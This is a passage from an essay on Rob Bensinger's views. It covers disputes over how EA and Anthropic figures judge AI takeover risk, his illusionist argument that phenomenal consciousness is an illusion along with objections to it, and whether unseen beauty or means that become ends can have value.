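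Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought both men had misdescribed the people involved. He wrote that parts of Bensinger's account fitted Anthropic's leaders but not the Open Philanthropy staff he knew, who had been studying the danger in detail for years. He advised readers to put very little trust in Bensinger's claims about other people's beliefs. Habryka defended the account as reasonably accurate about Anthropic's leaders and some EA leaders. Bensinger apologised for treating these groups as one and for sarcastically building his criticisms into his summaries of their views.

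Bensinger had made a related mistake about a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer, Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, had written that the risk of an AI takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger took this as a polite way of showing which side MacAskill was on, and concluded that he was fairly relaxed about the risk. Shlegeris told Bensinger that, as far as he knew, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover at around 5% and found that frightening. Bensinger still thought the review was evasive, but accepted that he should have asked MacAskill what he believed before writing a reply based on a guess.

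## Consciousness and what has value

Bensinger's change of mind about farm animals depended partly on which species he thought were conscious. His view of human consciousness has changed less. He thinks felt experience, in the sense philosophers argue about, does not exist even in people. On Facebook, he gave this as one reason beauty might matter even if nobody ever sees it.

He published his main texts on consciousness itself outside Facebook. In February 2017 he posted "Phenomenal consciousness is a quasiperceptual illusion: objections and replies" on his blog. He later linked to it in a Twitter exchange that contains the shortest version of his argument, and he copied the exchange to LessWrong.

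### The hard problem

When you look at a ripe tomato, light reaches your eyes, nerve cells send signals to your brain, and you can pick out the tomato and call it red. Scientists can hope to explain this by working out what each group of cells does. But the tomato also looks a certain way to you. The hard problem of consciousness, a term from David Chalmers, is to explain why the processing comes with any felt quality, and why it comes with this one instead of another. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia, and a being that has them is phenomenally conscious.

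Chalmers and others illustrate the difficulty with the philosophical zombie, or p-zombie, an imaginary atom-for-atom copy of a person that feels nothing. It still shouts when it stubs its toe, and it may write books about the mystery of consciousness. If such a creature is possible, the physical facts don't settle whether anyone feels anything.

*The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* lists three responses. Some physicalists, who think everything is physical, say qualia are real and physical. Dualists say qualia are real but not physical. Illusionists say qualia only seem to exist.

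Bensinger is an illusionist about consciousness. He held much the same view in 2014 but called it eliminativism, in an email he later quoted on LessWrong. The philosopher Keith Frankish, in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, considers that name misleading because it suggests that people who believe in qualia have merely made a theoretical error. Bensinger thinks the mistake is more like an optical illusion, in which two lines still look unequal after you measure them and find they are the same length. He says his own experience still seems undeniably real to him.

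### The argument against redness

On Twitter, Bensinger argued roughly as follows:

1. The exact redness of red must cause changes in the brain, or we couldn't know about it.
2. We know enough physics to rule out causes from outside physics.
3. The exact redness of red does not reduce to physics.
4. So the exact redness of red is not real.

The first two premises imply that any redness we know about must be physical, and the third implies that it isn't. Redness could still be real but have no effect on anybody's brain. In that case, nobody's belief in redness would come from detecting it, so the belief would not be evidence that redness exists.

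The first premise extends a rule that works for ordinary knowledge. You know how loud your fridge is because it shakes the air, which moves your eardrums, which send signals to your brain. A dualist might reply that you can know about something that hasn't affected you if you know its cause, as when you see lightning and expect thunder. In the same way, one brain event might cause both the redness and the belief in it. The premise holds up well against this reply, because people expect thunder only after learning that it follows lightning. If redness never affects brains, no brain could ever have learned what it goes with.

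The second premise is also strong, because nobody has found nerve cells breaking the laws that govern other matter. It is weaker against panpsychism, the view that even basic matter has some form of experience. A panpsychist can say that physics describes what particles do, while experience is part of what they are. Joe Carlsmith's *Grokking illusionism* (2021) tries to imagine illusionism being true. One commenter on the essay argued that basic consciousness is no more mysterious than basic matter. Another replied that this adds a new ingredient to the world that isn't needed to explain any observation. Bensinger thinks panpsychists must also choose between saying that experience interferes with physics and saying that it does nothing, but he admitted that this "isn't trivial to establish".

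The third premise is the weakest. Dualists accept it, but physicalists who believe in qualia don't. Katalin Balog writes in *Illusionism's discontent* that Frankish defends illusionism as the least unpalatable of three rather defective positions. Bensinger argued the same way in 2014, when he wrote that all the options looked bad, so both arguments depend on the strength of their case against the alternatives.

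Physicalists can point out that people can imagine impossible things. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave the example of prime numbers. You can imagine that 557 and 561 are both prime, but 561 is 3 × 11 × 17. Zombies may seem possible only because we know so little about how brains work. Or redness may be a brain process that we think about in two very different ways, just as people once thought Venus was two stars, the morning star and the evening star.

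Bensinger's best defence, in a later LessWrong comment, is that the premise describes what redness would have to be like. He wrote that if we had properties like the ones we seem to have, physicalism would be false. His 2014 email had described two features of these apparent properties. Experience seems to have an inside, with a viewpoint and things laid out before it. Red also seems to be one specific hue, although a different hue, or none at all, could apparently have played the same role in the brain. This defence resolves an apparent inconsistency, since he can use introspection to learn how redness seems without trusting it about what exists. But a physicalist can accept that redness seems this way and still deny that anything must really be this way to count as redness.

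### Whether "illusionism" is a misleading name

Eric Rogstad, who took part in the Twitter exchange, thought the name "illusionism" was misleading for a similar reason. Einstein showed that space and time are very different from what people had assumed, and nobody calls him an illusionist about them. Rogstad asked whether consciousness is more like space, which people had misunderstood, or like phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He also asked whether Bensinger would still be an illusionist if "consciousness" just meant whatever causes people to talk about their experiences.

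Frankish joined in to say that he uses the word in that neutral way and is still an illusionist, because he thinks only qualia are illusory. He had taken the same position in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), where he leaves open whether conscious experience involves real qualia or only the illusion of them. Bensinger also agreed that consciousness exists in some sense, but he insisted that illusionists deny something most people consider real, important and self-evident.

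Rogstad later made his complaint more specific in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He thought philosophers keep taking a vague everyday idea, adding dubious assumptions when they define it precisely, finding that the assumptions are false, and then calling the everyday idea an illusion. Carlsmith suspected that the dispute among physicalists is largely about words, because they agree about what the world contains and disagree only about whether that counts as consciousness.

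In his 2014 email, Bensinger had answered a cruder version of this objection. He argued that if "consciousness" meant only "whatever this is", anything could qualify, even a hat, so the word's meaning must include some theory. But Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, uses very little theory and defines the term by example. Sensations, vivid emotions and dreams are conscious, while the release of growth hormone is not. These examples rule out hats without assuming that consciousness is nonphysical or that people can't be wrong about it.

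So Bensinger needs evidence that most people mean something more than this. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay rightly asked whether anyone had studied people's intuitions about consciousness. Researchers could tell people that redness is a brain process and see how they respond. Rogstad's comparison with Einstein would be apt if most were content to keep calling it redness, but Bensinger would have a good case for his choice of name if most protested that this left out what they meant.

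Bensinger is blunter than Frankish about what the view implies. Carlsmith thought Frankish was "squirming a bit" when he avoided saying that people are zombies. Bensinger replied, "I think I just am a p-zombie." This is less alarming than it sounds, because a zombie has all the memories, attention and reactions of the person it copies, and Bensinger thinks nobody has ever had anything more.

### Whether an illusion needs someone to experience it

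Frankish's *Consciousness is not what it seems* (2025) starts from René Descartes, who found he could doubt whether he had a body but not whether he had thoughts. Another participant in the Twitter exchange used similar reasoning against Bensinger. Even if experience is an illusion, the person said, we undeniably experience the illusion. There is no water in a mirage, but there does seem to be an appearance of water.

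Bensinger agreed that his view sounds crazy, and said he would worry if it sounded obvious. He rejected the picture of the mind as an inner cinema with somebody watching the screen. He argued that a brain builds a model of its own activity, and that nothing outside the brain corrects the model when it is wrong. He imagined a calculator that can inspect its own sums and wrongly classifies them as "fluffy", but can still get 2 + 2 right. The calculator can make this mistake without anybody feeling any fluffiness, because it only has to represent its sums as fluffy.

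Carlsmith found it helpful to think of experience as the content of a story. If you stare at a flag printed in the wrong colours and then look away, you may see a red stripe that isn't there. Illusionists say only that your brain represents a red stripe. Nothing red has to exist in your mind for that to happen, just as a story can describe a unicorn that doesn't exist.

One commenter accepted that the brain produces such a story but asked why the story feels like anything. Carlsmith answered that it doesn't, and that the feeling is part of what the story describes. Another commenter made the better objection that we can only explain what "blueness" means by pointing to the experience of seeing blue. On this view, whatever the brain is doing at that moment is blueness itself, so it can't be a false report of blueness. Bensinger has to reply that "blueness" means more than this pointing can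 convey, which leads back to his disagreement with Schwitzgebel.

In the LessWrong comment, Bensinger challenges Descartes's certainty. Even if one group of neurons had infallible knowledge of its own state, a stray gamma ray could corrupt the signal on its way to the neurons that move your hands, so you could never be certain of what you write about your experience. Someone could reply that some tiny part of the brain is certain but can't tell the rest. Bensinger asks for a diagram of how anyone could build a part that could not be wrong and could rationally know that it could not be wrong. He also points out that people often misjudge their own motives but rarely the size of a chair, which is a reason to trust the outward senses over introspection when they conflict.

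These are good arguments against absolute certainty, since they show that introspection could be wrong about qualia. But someone can be wrong about why they shouted at their brother and still be right that their tooth hurts. Bensinger needs his numbered argument, including its doubtful third premise, to show that introspection is actually wrong about qualia.

Illusionists also have yet to explain how the illusion works. Frankish concedes that for now they can offer only vague sketches. Bensinger noted in the comments on Carlsmith's essay that even dualists should expect an explanation to exist, because they agree that a zombie's brain would physically produce all the same claims about consciousness. *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* works through how such an explanation might begin. A zombie that reads "Paris in the the springtime" may report only one "the", because the part of its brain that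 produces speech receives a tidied-up version of the text. An observer would find that zombies can report some of their mental processing and not the rest. Explaining why a zombie would insist that red has a hue it can't describe takes further steps.

### Two maps of one world

A LessWrong commenter on the copied exchange defended qualia by treating physics as one of several maps of the world. In the commenter's example, Mr Smith died because a bullet entered his heart, but also because somebody pulled a trigger and because somebody had recently insured his life. These explanations are compatible, and the commenter argued that you can likewise scream both because your pain fibres fired and because it hurt. Physicalists give the physical map priority because they expect every other map to reduce to it. Since Bensinger agrees that qualia don't reduce, the commenter thought Bensinger had given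 up the reason for that priority.

Bensinger asked how anyone could have found out about the second map. You know that your shoelace is untied because light bounces off it into your eyes and your brain processes the signal. He wanted a similar account of how people learned about qualia, and he used two imaginary video games to show why such an account is difficult to give.

In the first game, the player has working controls and a brain too complex for the game to contain. The player's character can talk about the player's living room because the player controls it. This setup is like interactionism, the view that a nonphysical mind acts on matter.

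In the second game, the player wears a headset and sees everything but has no controls, and nothing that happens in the game reflects the player's existence. A programmer could write characters who talk about an outside world, but then the programmer would be influencing the game, not the player. This is like epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects. Bensinger objects that people describe the second game and then talk as if they were playing the first. If qualia have no effects, they can't be the reason anyone types the word "qualia".

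The commenter replied that this was not their view. They thought that mental causes are real but not physical, and that there is only one world, so there is no separate player in a headset. The correction is fair, but a similar problem remains. The explanations of Mr Smith's death are compatible because someone who knew all the physical facts could work out the rest, and the commenter denied that this is true of pain. Either the feeling of pain affects the scream in some way that the nerve fibres don't, in which case physics is incomplete, or it has no additional effect. The commenter could avoid this choice by saying that the feeling and the firing of the nerve fibres are the same event, but that is physicalism with qualia, which Bensinger's third premise was supposed to rule out.

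### Beauty that nobody sees

In a Facebook comment, probably from 2019, Bensinger answered someone who had asked why having beauty in the world might matter. He took the question to be about beautiful objects, whether or not anyone experiences them, and gave four reasons they might matter.

His first reason was that, if he had to give up nothing for it, he would rather a beautiful, intricate planet existed than a dull one, even if nobody could ever see or visit it. He called this a weak preference and worried that his brain might be bad at imagining a planet he could never encounter. The worry is justified, because comparing the planets requires picturing them, and picturing the beautiful one is already a way of enjoying it.

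His second reason was that some people say they value beauty terminally, meaning for its own sake rather than for what it brings about. Bensinger thought some of them were probably right about their own values, because human tastes are so odd and varied. Even if he didn't share the preference, he would want to give it some weight out of altruism and cooperation. This is the strongest of the four reasons because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. But it makes beauty matter only because somebody cares about it, so it gives no reason to prefer a beautiful universe where nobody has ever cared about beauty.

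The third reason was that morality may be just one part of human values, with no sharp line between it and taste. Bensinger pointed out that he can value another person's happiness without experiencing it or knowing about it, and asked why he couldn't also value things that aren't conscious. This argument has a gap, because the other person does experience the happiness. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can consistently care about a stranger's happiness.

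The fourth reason draws on his doubts about consciousness. If phenomenal consciousness is "fuzzy or fake", he argued, our preferences are less likely to be about exactly the things that have it, which removes the main reason for thinking unseen beauty can't matter. He added that we should react to a brain state the same way whether someone calls it agony or a pattern of firing neurons. People often respond to physical systems aesthetically, so if we fully understood brains, our dislike of suffering might turn out to be partly a dislike of ugly arrangements in them. He imagined a brain state that almost looks conscious going through the motions of being tortured. Our ideal selves might find this disgusting even if they were sure it wasn't conscious.

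That example is plausible, but it doesn't support his conclusion about the unseen planet. Bensinger believes that brains contain something real that plays the role of pain and pleasure. A person who learns that pain isn't what they thought can still care about that real thing, just as someone who learns that heat is molecular motion still wants a warm house. He allowed for this by mentioning the "closest non-fake counterparts" of experiences, which brains have and an empty planet lacks. His doubts about consciousness are therefore a much stronger reason to care about borderline brains than to care about scenery.

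Carlsmith's best guess was that accepting illusionism would greatly change people's ethics. Bensinger's case suggests it need not change their main concerns, since he had been an illusionist for at least five years when he wrote in April 2019 that the possible suffering of farm animals was worth worrying about.

### Means that become ends

In the same Facebook comment, Bensinger described a fallacy he thought was common in discussions of value. Someone notices that people want X, and works out that they came to want it because it is useful for getting Y and Z. They then conclude that nobody loses anything if X disappears, as long as people still get Y and Z.

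Means can turn into ends, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a student learns to cook to save money and after ten years loves cooking. Free restaurant meals would save more money, but the student would lose something if they had to give up cooking for them. Bensinger thought a surprisingly large share of human values began this way. Even if people first came to like beautiful landscapes because those places had food and water, someone with a full fridge can still value a landscape for itself.

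But not every means becomes an end. A person who has always saved money may realise on reflection that they only ever wanted security. How a preference began is some evidence of its current purpose. A good test is whether the person would still want the thing if they already had everything it used to bring them.

Bensinger went further and wrote that it seems "wrong and dangerous" to count only some expressed human preferences as valid. Counting them all is a sensible default for anyone tempted to discard values they don't understand, but it is less helpful when preferences conflict. It also means counting a wish to see one's enemies suffer, and he didn't explain how much weight such a preference should get.

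He called his idea about beauty "ridiculously speculative" and warned against relying on it or trying to "lock in" such ideas for civilisation. He wanted people to keep the possibilities in mind until they could work out how to test them. The same caution applies to the view that only conscious experience matters, because a civilisation that locked that in might destroy things that people turn out to value for their own sake.
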